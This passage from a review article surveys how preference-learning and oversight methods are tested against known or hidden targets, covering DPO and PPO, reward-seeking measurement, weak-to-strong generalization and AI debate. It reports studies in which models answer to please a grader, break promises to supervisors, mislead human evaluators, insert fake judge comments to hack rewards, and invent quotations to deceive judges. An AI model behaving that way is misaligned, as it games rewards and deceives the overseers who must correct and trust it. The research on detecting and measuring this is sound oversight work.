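Here π₀(y) is the starting policy's probability of reply y, r(y) is its reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the starting policy gives each of two replies half the time, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With β = 1, the best policy gives the better reply 73% of the time, for an average reward of 0.73 at a KL divergence of 0.11 nats from the starting policy. With β = 0.5, it gives the better reply 88% of the time, for an average reward of 0.88 at 0.33 nats. No policy can get a higher average reward at the same KL divergence, so these points lie on a frontier.

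DPO uses the same formula in reverse. With β = 1, a policy that produces the two continuations 73% and 27% of the time implies a reward gap of ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1, which is the true gap.

Across 22 training runs with different methods and settings, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every distance from the reference model. It also beat the PPO runs that used the classifier's own scores as the reward. Those runs had no target to infer, so they must have earned less because PPO optimized poorly. The test therefore mixes how well a method infers the target with how well it trains the policy.

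A classifier isn't a perfectly exact target either. Rafailov and colleagues switched to a larger one because the default gave somewhat inaccurate rewards.

### Arithmetic puzzles

*(N, K)-Puzzle* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a target that a program can check exactly. The model receives N whole numbers between 1 and 13 and has to combine them by arithmetic to reach K. To make 24 from 2, 3, 4 and 6, for example, it could write 4 + 6 = 10, 10 − 2 = 8, 8 × 3 = 24. A fully correct answer earns 1. Correct arithmetic that ends at the wrong number, such as 8 + 3 = 11, earns 0.1. An answer with false arithmetic, such as 8 × 3 = 22, earns 0.

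A small model was trained from scratch on this kind of arithmetic alone, so it couldn't have seen the puzzles anywhere else. Before any preference training, it solved 43.5% of new puzzles with familiar combinations of N and K, but only 8.8% of puzzles with either of two unfamiliar combinations (three numbers making 18 and four numbers making 27).

They then trained a reward model on the program's scores and used it to pick the best of several attempts. The table compares the reward model with the program.

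| Puzzles | Attempts | Solved, reward model picks | Solved, program picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 5 | 60.0% | 61.9% |
| Unfamiliar | 5 | 10.5% | 14.4% |
| Unfamiliar | 20 | 12.7% | 26.9% |

On familiar puzzles, the reward model was almost as good as the exact check. On unfamiliar puzzles, 20 attempts included a correct answer 26.9% of the time, but the reward model picked it in less than half of those cases.

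PPO gave a similar result. The policy kept improving on both familiar and unfamiliar puzzles when it was trained on the program's scores. With the reward model's scores, it improved for about 2,500 steps and then fell below its starting level, because it had begun to produce answers unlike any in the reward model's training data.

For DPO, Zhang and colleagues paired 86,000 of the model's failed attempts with correct solutions. DPO needed a large β to avoid overfitting, and it did not beat the starting model on unfamiliar puzzles at any setting. They also tested a related method, identity preference optimization (IPO). DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected replies widens, while IPO's loss is lowest at a fixed gap of 1/(2β). IPO was less sensitive to the choice of β, but it is unclear whether it helped on unfamiliar puzzles, because the paper reports an improvement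 in one place and none in another.

DPO's weak results may be due to the feedback it received, so these results don't prove that PPO is the better algorithm. PPO received scores for 2.56 million fresh attempts, while DPO received a fixed set of pairs whose correct solutions came from data the model had already trained on.

### When direct and reward-model methods diverge

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, worked out when DPO and RLHF should give different results, assuming unlimited comparisons and perfect optimization. They measured success by the true reward minus the KL penalty. Whether the results differ depends on whether the reward model is flexible enough to represent the true reward and the policy model is flexible enough to represent the optimal policy.

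| | Reward model can express the target | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can express the best behaviour** | Same result | DPO does at least as well |
| **Policy can't** | RLHF does at least as well | Either can win |

If the reward model is too limited, RLHF optimizes the wrong score. DPO avoids this because it doesn't use a separate reward model. If the policy is too limited, RLHF can still learn the right reward and then find the best policy that the model can represent. DPO finds the policy whose probabilities best predict the comparisons, which may not be the one with the highest reward. Online DPO, which collects new comparisons during training, doesn't eliminate this problem.

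Shi and colleagues found that, with limited data, DPO can do worse than training a reward model first, even if the reward model and the policy are both flexible enough. In their example, the policy writes two tokens, and the reward for the first depends on only a few of many features, say 10 out of 1,000. Ignoring constants, a reward model fitted to use few features has an error of about 10 × ln(1,000)/n, or 69/n, after n comparisons, while DPO's error is about 1,000/n. DPO needs more data because a policy has to account for what is likely to follow the first token to choose it well. DPO therefore has to learn a mixture of the reward and the starting model's behavior, and this mixture can depend on all 1,000 features.

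They checked the theory with small language models, using a gold reward model as the target. RLHF did better when they limited the policy by freezing half of its layers, and online DPO did better when they limited the reward model by training only its last part. The first test was generous to RLHF, which used the gold model itself instead of having to learn a reward. In a separate experiment with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, reward models did better than DPO's implicit reward when data were scarce.

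Shi and colleagues attribute DPO's better performance on film reviews to a weak reward model. This could explain why DPO beat ordinary PPO, but not why it also beat PPO trained on the true reward.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared eight algorithms in about 240 training runs, using synthetic preferences and models of four sizes, up to 7 billion parameters. Among 20 variants of DPO, the choice of formula changed scores by about 1 percentage point. The general type of training changed them by about 10 points, and model size by about 50.

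The ranking of the algorithms changed with model size, the task, and how strictly the checker matched answers. An experimenter who uses an exact check therefore still makes a choice that can determine which algorithm ranks first. The researchers warn that human preferences might produce different rankings.

### Asking for the target in words

Some methods return a description of the target, which a person can compare with the planted rule. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) turns a set of comparisons into a "constitution", a short list of principles in plain English. A language model suggests principles that could explain the choice in each comparison. The method merges similar suggestions, tests how well each one predicts the recorded choices, and keeps the best five. A language model then judges the pairs using the list, and the score is how often it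 agrees with the original choices.

To test this, Findeis and colleagues made three datasets of 30 pairs, basing each dataset on three known principles. The first used arbitrary preferences for cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon ice cream over raspberry. The second used conventional preferences for truthful, helpful and polite answers. The third reversed the second, favoring false, useless and rude answers.

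| Planted principles | Agreement without a constitution | Agreement with a constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Conventional | 100% | 92.2% |
| Reversed | 0% | 84.4% |

With conventional principles, the language model's answers matched every choice in the dataset before it was given a constitution, so a high score on it is no evidence that the method discovered anything. Other simple targets carry the same risk, because film reviews, arithmetic puzzles and maths problems like those that researchers use to test debate between AI systems are all common on the web. Arbitrary or reversed principles reduce the risk, as does training a model from scratch, but these measures also make the test less like real use.

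The method was scored on the same 30 pairs it learned from. A reward model trained on those pairs got 100% on all three datasets, possibly by memorizing them. Five short principles leave much less room for memorizing, so the constitution's 86.7% is more informative than the reward model's 100%. On the arbitrary dataset, where a perfect method would have needed only three principles, agreement was 52% with one principle, 75% with three and 90% with ten.

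A constitution can also score well without correctly stating the planted principles. Findeis and colleagues found that the constitutions often closely matched those principles, but they note that several constitutions may explain the same choices equally well, which is another case of the identifiability problem.

*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) introduces Obj-Disco, a method that starts from a reward signal and a series of copies of a policy saved during training. Obj-Disco looks for prompts on which its current list of objectives predicts the reward badly. A language model reads how the policy's replies to those prompts changed during training and suggests new objectives. Obj-Disco adds the one that most improves the prediction, if other language models can score it consistently and it follows a steady trend. It then repeats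 the process and gives each objective a weight.

To score the result, Chen and colleagues train a new policy on the discovered objectives and compute its *Model-Fit*:

Model-Fit = true reward of the new policy / true reward of a policy trained on the true reward

In the controlled tests, the true reward was an equal mix of three objectives. For summaries, these were thoroughness, clarity and family-friendly language. Obj-Disco consistently scored above 90%. Asking a language model for a list of objectives sometimes came close, but the results varied more.

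A Model-Fit of 90% doesn't mean that the method found 90% of the objectives, because the measure also includes reward that the policy would have earned without training. If the starting policy earns 0.70 and full training raises this to 0.80, a policy that learned nothing has a Model-Fit of 87.5%. An objective such as "give more detail" could also score well as a proxy for thoroughness. In one example, Chen and colleagues asked for five objectives. The first three closely matched the planted ones, and the other two seemed to be narrower versions of them.

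These targets are rules stated in words, but they aren't exact, because a language model judges how clear or thorough a summary is. In a separate study, people picked the matching objective out of four 39.9% of the time when they saw sample replies chosen by Obj-Disco, and 25.5% of the time when they saw randomly chosen samples.

Chen and colleagues also applied Obj-Disco to an existing reward model for helpfulness. In 58.8% of 34 trials, Obj-Disco listed an objective that a language model flagged as misaligned, such as being more permissive about illegal acts. This figure isn't a recovery rate, because nobody had planted an objective in that reward model.

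### Following the request or the grader

Even an exact check can't show why a model gave the right answer. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a model from late in training that was asked for a random odd number. The prompt also contained what looked like stray data about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

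Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, call this *reward-seeking*, meaning that the model acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. In ordinary training, following the request usually also satisfies the grader, just as the coin and the end of the level coincided in CoinRun. To separate the two, the researchers change what the model believes about the grader.

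Models may distrust a claim in a prompt, so the researchers train the belief in. They write synthetic news articles, papers and textbooks that treat the claim as true, and train two copies of the model on opposite versions. One copy learns that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary for-loops. The other copy learns the reverse. The measure is the *grader gap*:

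Grader gap = rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate in the second

If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points. A model that follows the user would have a negative gap. If the documents increased the use of comprehensions merely by mentioning them, both copies would use more of them and the gap would stay near zero. The researchers repeated the test, replacing the user with OpenAI's leadership and with a fictional EU regulation.

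They applied this to saved copies of OpenAI's o3 model from a capabilities-focused training run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training. The gap stayed small when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

The effect extended to honesty. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds it can't finish the task without it. The researchers taught one copy that the grader rewards finishing by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and taught the other copy the reverse. Early in training, this made little difference to how often the model kept its promise, but late in training it made a large difference. A second test, where the model is pressured to falsify reports, showed the same pattern. A model like this could pass an honesty test because it believes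 the grader rewards honesty, then behave differently where it expects no grading.

Højmark and colleagues checked the measure on models with known tendencies. Redwood Research, another safety lab, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit flaws in its grading. That version's grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The researchers also trained three models, one each to please the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each model sided with the one it had been trained to please. All of these checks used coding style, so they support the honesty results only indirectly.

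## Oversight methods tested against a hidden answer key

In the tests so far, the teacher has had access to the target. People who supervise a very capable AI system may not, and its work may be too long or too hard for them to judge. Researchers study this problem with questions whose answers they know. They hide the answers from the overseer (a person or a weaker model) and measure how often an oversight method leads the overseer to the right answer.

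Ajeya Cotra proposed a test of this kind, called *sandwiching*, in 2021. The model's ability at some task falls between that of two groups of people. For example, people with no medical training might try to get good medical advice from a model without consulting a doctor. Doctors then grade the advice, so their judgment serves as the answer key.

Bowman and co-authors ran the first trials in 2022. People answered difficult multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot that often made mistakes. These people did substantially better than the chatbot alone and better than people without it. Bowman and co-authors saw plain conversation as a simple baseline that better methods should beat.

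### When training fools the overseer

An overseer who can't check an answer may approve whatever looks right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes this worse. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The hidden answer key came from readers with no time limit. In the other task, the model wrote programs, and the hidden key was a set of tests, 34 per problem on average.

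For the questions, reward models trained on human judgments provided the training reward. For the programs, the researchers first watched people check code. Because people mostly tried a few simple tests, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. After training, 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program.

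| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, but the trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When the researchers trained a model on correctness itself, it gave more right answers and misled people far less when it was wrong.

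In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found a simpler explanation for the question-answering results. The training code cut off each passage after a few hundred tokens, which left too little information to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model did not receive the passage. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

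Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Training against the general reward model then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they withheld part of the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected by chance. Even then, accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose, so the original result may also have depended on the older model.

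The researchers didn't repeat the human evaluations or retest the other reward model. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the programming result.

The original researchers defended the setup as realistic in a reply published with the LessWrong version of the critique. They argued that many developers can't afford to train on long texts and that people with little time can't check a long passage. But this defence limits the question-answering result to cases where neither the model nor its grader can find the answer. The programming result is better evidence about ordinary training, although it comes from only ten evaluators.

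Wen, Zhong and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at spotting bad code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than guessing on Wen and Zhong's own model. Researchers who train hidden objectives into models and then search for them therefore risk overestimating how well their methods would work on other models.

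### Learning from a weaker teacher

One response to a weak overseer is to train a model that does better than the overseer's labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this with a small model in place of the human overseer. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct answers, then have it label new examples. Some of its labels are wrong.
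2. Train a large model, the student, on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could have done.

They measured success by the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

The ceiling is the accuracy of the copy trained on correct answers. If the teacher gets 60% right, the student gets 72% right and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 12/20, or 60%. A student that copies its teacher exactly, mistakes included, has a PGR of 0.

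A student can beat its teacher because it may already be able to do the task. The teacher's labels then only have to indicate which task to do. For example, a large model that can write complicated code can probably also detect, to some degree, whether the code does what the user asked.

Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often had a PGR above 50%. On chess puzzles, PGR could exceed 40% when teacher and student were close in size, but was near zero with the smallest teachers. The weakest result was on the task closest to RLHF, predicting which chatbot reply people prefer, where PGR was usually about 10%.

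Students did better on most language tasks when training also rewarded them for being confident in their own predictions, even when these contradicted the teacher. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. The added reward helped less when teacher and student were similar in size. Training a series of models of increasing size, each on the labels of the one before, helped for chess but made little difference on the language tasks and none on chatbot preferences.

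Students also learned their teachers' mistakes. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell during its first pass through the training data. Stopping at peak accuracy, which the researchers needed the answer key to find, would have added about 15 percentage points to the PGR on language tasks and 5 on chatbot preferences.

Later work has tried to explain these limits. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves bounds on the student's performance that depend on the teacher's accuracy and on whether the teacher's confidence matches how often it is right. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) analyses three approaches and finds that each falls short in the paper's theoretical framework. In one of the paper's experiments, GPT-3.5-Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from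 weaker models. *Trust Functions* (2026) tries to learn which of the teacher's labels to trust. According to the paper, confident mistakes can ruin the student's training when the new examples differ from those the teacher learned on.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies reinforcement learning with very few examples, with noisy rewards, and with rewards that the model generates itself. Performance on new problems improved along with the training reward when that reward climbed slowly, but a model whose reward quickly reached its maximum had mostly memorized the training data. A small Llama model failed in all three settings until the researchers trained it on more text from the subject and on written-out reasoning. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reports that AI agents working as researchers reached a PGR of 0.97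 with small models, compared with 0.23 for human researchers.

These methods work only if the student already has some concept of the target. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested a case where it didn't, using a method with no outside labels. The researchers planted a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked a model only which poem was better. The method did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model's concept of a good poem favored mentions of the sun.

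### Debate and its baselines

Other methods try to help the overseer judge. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two models argue for different answers and a judge picks one. They hoped lying would be harder than refuting a lie, so that a judge could recognise a truth it couldn't have found alone.

Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer, or with a judge who gets no help. Whether debate looks better than consultancy can depend on how the consultant's answer is chosen. Suppose an expert model is right 80% of the time, and the judge believes anything a lone consultant argues. The judge will be right 50% of the time if the experimenter makes the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, and 80% of the time if the consultant argues for its own answer. A debate after which the judge is right 70%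 of the time looks better than the first consultancy and worse than the second.

The benefit of debate also depends on what the judge can read. In 2024, Khan and co-authors tested debate on questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. Debate raised accuracy from 48% to 76% for judges that were weaker models and from 60% to 88% for human judges. In the same year, Kenton, Siegel and co-authors tried debate on mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see the whole problem. Debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy on these tasks and didn't consistently beat a judge answering alone. So some of the benefit in the story experiments probably came from debaters quoting evidence that the judges lacked.

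### Experts who may change their minds

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested an alternative in which two expert models try to settle their disagreement. In each turn, the models look for the crux, the point their disagreement depends on, and either may switch to the other's answer, whereas in a debate each has to keep defending its original answer.

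The study used 620 difficult science and general knowledge questions, selected because exactly one of the two experts was right on each. Much weaker models served as judges.

| Who answers | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 49.2% |
| Judge after reading two separate consultants | 57.0% |
| Judge after disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| The better of the two experts alone | 64.6% |

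Debate more than doubled the judge's accuracy compared with no help. But exactly one expert is right on each of these questions, so choosing between them at random would score 50%. Debate gave the judge two good candidates but did not visibly help it tell which was correct. The judge would have scored highest by always following the better expert, although an overseer without the answer key might not know which one that is.

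In disagreement resolution, the experts reached agreement at least 96% of the time, and one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases, so the result depended mostly on the experts. GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking led judges to the right answer 67.6% of the time, slightly more often than the better of the two did alone. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 did so 56.5% of the time, less than the 59.3% for separate consultants. With stronger judges, debate did slightly better than disagreement resolution.

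Jiang and colleagues assume that the expert models are honest. If both were dishonest, they could mislead the judge by agreeing on a wrong answer, which a judge this trusting would accept.

### Debate as a source of reward labels

A judge's verdict can also be used as a training reward. Approving a bad answer then does more harm than rejecting a good one, because it trains the model to give bad answers. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether a critic makes these verdicts more accurate. One model solved a problem and argued for its solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. In the baseline, the model argued for its solution without a critic.

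The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers that a program could check. The score, *macro-F1*, averages how well the judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so it penalizes a judge that approves everything. If 70% of answers are correct, such a judge is right 70% of the time, but its macro-F1 is 41%.

| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 from debate |
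|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge stopped checking its claims. Without a critic, the gpt-oss judge worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts. With a critic, that fell to 16% to 31%, and the judge tended to summarize the criticism and treat it as evidence.

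Debate cut the rate of wrongly approved solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points in the successful pairings. Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's first message, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. Elasky and colleagues point out that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. They also did not train any model on the verdicts.

### Training against the judge

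A model in training can learn to exploit any errors the judge still makes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. They used the correct answers only to measure accuracy and never showed them to the judge.

The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured it, the solver received a reward of 0.75. In the debate version, a critic argued that the solution was wrong and received the remaining 0.25. A single model learned both roles.

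Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver learned to write comments that appeared to come from the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. With a critic, the solver didn't learn to do this, and its accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer, which helps developers who can't see where the peak is.

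Debate also raised peak accuracy to 74.7%, from 72.6% for the model trained without a critic. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so Kenton, Janzer and colleagues report that debate recovered 45% of the gap. Burns and colleagues' formula instead starts from the weak overseer's own accuracy, which was 66.7% here. By that measure, debate would recover 76% of the gap, and training without a critic would recover 56%. PGR figures from different studies are comparable only if they start from the same kind of baseline.

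In early debate training experiments, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limiting criticisms to 50 to 150 words stopped this, but also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors. Some critics had instructions to confirm correct solutions but found fault anyway, because they earned a reward only when the solver lost.

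When the researchers weakened the judge further, accuracy held up well only if the solver could rebut the critic, which had by then begun inventing quotations. In a similar experiment in 2026, Wells and co-authors also found that accuracy rose while the critic learned to deceive the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues suspect that the earlier experiment suffered from easy problems and from a limit on how long its model could reason.

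### Human judges and AI judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied judges who start with an opinion. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about little-known developments in science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, taking three short turns apiece. Judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate. About half of the human judges started with the right general view of the topic and half with the wrong one.

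People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. In a separate group that had a single consultant instead, accuracy barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group had more room to improve because it started well below the 50% expected from guessing, but it also finished higher.

AI judges had mixed results. The table shows those that received no instructions about what to believe.

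| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The title is therefore too strong, since GPT-5.2 did improve. Most of these judges also started out knowing far more than the human participants, so they had less to correct. To make the comparison fairer, Carro and colleagues instructed some models to hold a false view. Debate then lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5% to 20.2%. But a model instructed to believe something may behave differently from a person who is honestly mistaken.

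Combining several people's verdicts helped more than having them discuss the debate afterward, which added nothing. When votes were weighted by confidence, the accuracy of groups of people rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. In panels of copies of the same AI model, judges in the minority gave up a correct view more often than they corrected a mistaken one. The reverse was true in panels of different models.

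### Why the results disagree

These studies use the word "debate" for quite different tests.

| Study | Judge | Questions | What the judge can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and co-authors | People and weaker models | About a story | The arguments, but not the whole story |
| Jiang and colleagues | Much weaker models | Only those where exactly one expert is right | The question and both experts' arguments |
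| Elasky and colleagues | Weaker models | Nearly all of a set of code and logic problems | The problem, solution and criticism |
| Kenton, Janzer and colleagues | One weaker model | Unsolved and solved mathematics problems alike | The problem, solution and criticism |
| Carro and colleagues | People and models | Obscure facts, with two options | The arguments |

The choice of questions can change a judge's accuracy even if the judge behaves the same way. Suppose two experts agree on the right answer to 60 questions out of 100 and split on the other 40, with one of them right each time. A judge who accepts every agreement and guesses on the rest scores 80% on the full set but 50% on the 40 disputed questions. Jiang and colleagues report only on disputed questions, so their accuracies can't be compared directly with those from a full benchmark.

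A judge who knows little has more to gain from debate, as people did in Carro and colleagues' experiment. But the judge also needs enough knowledge to check an argument, and the smallest models often lack it. That may be why debate did badly with Jiang and colleagues' judges and with the 4-billion-parameter judges in two of the other studies.

Critics in Elasky and colleagues' design may also agree, and their agreement is useful information. When debaters must instead defend assigned answers, one side always argues for the wrong answer, and the judge learns nothing from their disagreement.

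### Answers that nobody knows

The main objection to all of these tests is that somebody already knew the answers, whereas oversight methods are meant for work that nobody can check. A known but hidden answer may be much easier to get from a model than one that nobody knows.

Burns and colleagues raise two versions of this objection to their own work. First, their student models were pretrained on a great deal of text by people who could do the tasks, which may have made the right answers unusually easy to elicit. Superhuman knowledge might be harder to elicit. Second, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so a student trained on human labels might learn to predict its overseer's answers, mistakes included, more easily than GPT-4 learned to imitate a much smaller model.

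Researchers also use the answer key while developing a method. Burns and colleagues checked their results against the correct labels many times, although they held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks for later. On a question nobody can answer, researchers would have no correct labels to help them choose the best version of a method.

The test questions may also be too tidy. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) used less tidy datasets to test methods for drawing out a model's knowledge. Some datasets had a feature that stood out more than truth did, some had far more of one kind of answer than the other, and some included questions with no answer the model could know. Every method the researchers tested did worse when another feature stood out, and many were overconfident on questions about what is right or wrong.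 Combining methods helped only partly. The researchers warn that such failures could go unnoticed without correct labels.

Burns and colleagues defend these tests by arguing that researchers can make them more realistic one step at a time, as with the difficult datasets. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues add that developers may well use each generation of models to judge the next, much as their experiment did. They accept that value judgments could differ from mathematics, because a judge may find it harder to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one.

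Elasky and colleagues suggest two checks before using debate on a new kind of task: whether the critic is better than the judge, and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. The first check requires some known correct answers, so it could work for tasks where answers take a lot of work to get, such as research that experts can evaluate after months of experiments, but not for questions that no one can settle.

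The objection is weaker when a method fails, because a judge who can't choose between two answers to a settled question is unlikely to do better on an open one. But a failure may come from a flaw in the experiment, as Chandna and colleagues found when they gave the model the rest of the story.

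## People who are taught the target

A programmed teacher chooses by a rule that the experimenter wrote. With real users, the experimenter knows neither their goal nor the rule that turns it into choices. Some researchers test a case in between, where they teach people a goal, have those people give the feedback, and score the learner against that goal.

Christiano and colleagues taught their contractors the target loosely, through short task descriptions that didn't exactly match the built-in rewards. Later researchers have taught the target in more detail and checked that people understood it.

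### Paying people to want something

Economists face a similar problem when they test theories of markets, because they need to know how much each buyer values the goods. Vernon Smith set out a solution, *induced value theory*, in *Experimental economics* (1976). The experimenter gives worthless tokens a value by promising to pay for them.

Suppose an experimenter promises to pay a buyer $5 for the first token they buy, $3 for the second and $1 for the third. If tokens cost $2 each, the buyer earns the most by buying two, for a profit of $4. The experimenter can work out how many tokens the buyer should buy at any price without knowing the buyer's tastes.

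Smith (1980), in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, reports two experiments, with 27 and 47 people, in which the buyers' values rose from round to round. A theory by Kenneth Arrow predicted that prices would stay below the level at which supply equals demand. Smith had set everyone's values, so he could calculate that level. Prices eventually rose above it.

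The method works only if people prefer more money to less. The effort of deciding must also be small compared with the payment, or people may avoid the effort instead of pursuing the goal. Finally, people must not care how their earnings compare with others', so experimenters usually keep payments private.

Smith also discussed experiments in which people only pretend to earn a profit. He thought these could be informative, but that their results were more likely to depend on the particular experimenter, participants and task. In *Method in Experiment* (2002), he pointed out that every experiment relies on unstated assumptions, such as that the payments are adequate and the instructions clear. If people don't behave as a theory predicts, one of these assumptions may be wrong rather than the theory.

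### A delivery game

Knox and colleagues taught people a target expressed in dollars. A van moves one square at a time around a 10-by-10 grid, earning and losing money as follows.

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching the destination, which ends the delivery | +$50 |
| Hitting a sheep, which also ends it | −$50 |
| Each move on ordinary road | −$1 |
| Each move on brick | −$2 |
| Driving onto a coin | +$1 |
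| Driving onto a roadblock | −$1 |

The researchers designed the game so that people could easily recognize bad driving but would struggle to work out the best route from most squares. Participants read the rules, drove the van on practice maps that each taught one or two rules, and then made two deliveries on the test map.

Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, most of them three moves long. They could choose either clip, call them the same, or answer "can't tell", which the researchers discarded. The final dataset had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The learner was given the features of the grid that might matter, but had to estimate their dollar values from the comparisons.

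Knox and colleagues call this a common way to test methods that learn from human judgments, and cite a 2020 study by Cui and co-authors as another example.

### What people compare

The researchers used these choices to test two accounts of how people judge clips. The usual one, the *total-reward account*, assumes that people add up the reward collected within each clip. The *regret account* assumes that people judge how far the moves in a clip fall short of the best available ones. If every move has a certain outcome, the regret of a clip is:

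regret = best possible total from the start − (reward in the clip + best possible total from the end)

Suppose each move scores −1, there is no prize, and the van starts five moves from its goal. The best possible total from the start is −5. A clip of two moves towards the goal scores −2 and ends three moves away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. A clip of two moves in the wrong direction also scores −2 but ends seven moves away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The total-reward account predicts an even split between these clips. With the Bradley–Terry rule applied to the regrets, the regret account predicts that people will choose the first clip 98% of the time.

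The accounts can also predict opposite choices. Knox and colleagues describe one clip of a car speeding towards a wall it hasn't hit yet, and another of a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The total-reward account predicts that people will choose the speeding car, because it has lost nothing so far, while the regret account predicts that they will choose the escape.

The researchers scored each account by averaging the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each choice people made, so lower scores are better. Guessing scores 0.69, the total-reward account scored 0.62 and the regret account scored 0.57. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 56%, so the regret account was better, but neither account predicted individual choices well. The researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the accounts disagree, so the difference might not be the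 same for an ordinary mix of clips.

A more flexible model, which could weight the parts of the regret formula separately, scored 0.55. It gave the van's final position almost as much weight as the reward collected, but its starting position only about half as much. People did look ahead, but they only partly allowed for how good or bad the van's starting position was. Adding a fixed chance of a random answer, as Christiano and colleagues had done, didn't improve any of the models.

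### Recovering the dollar values

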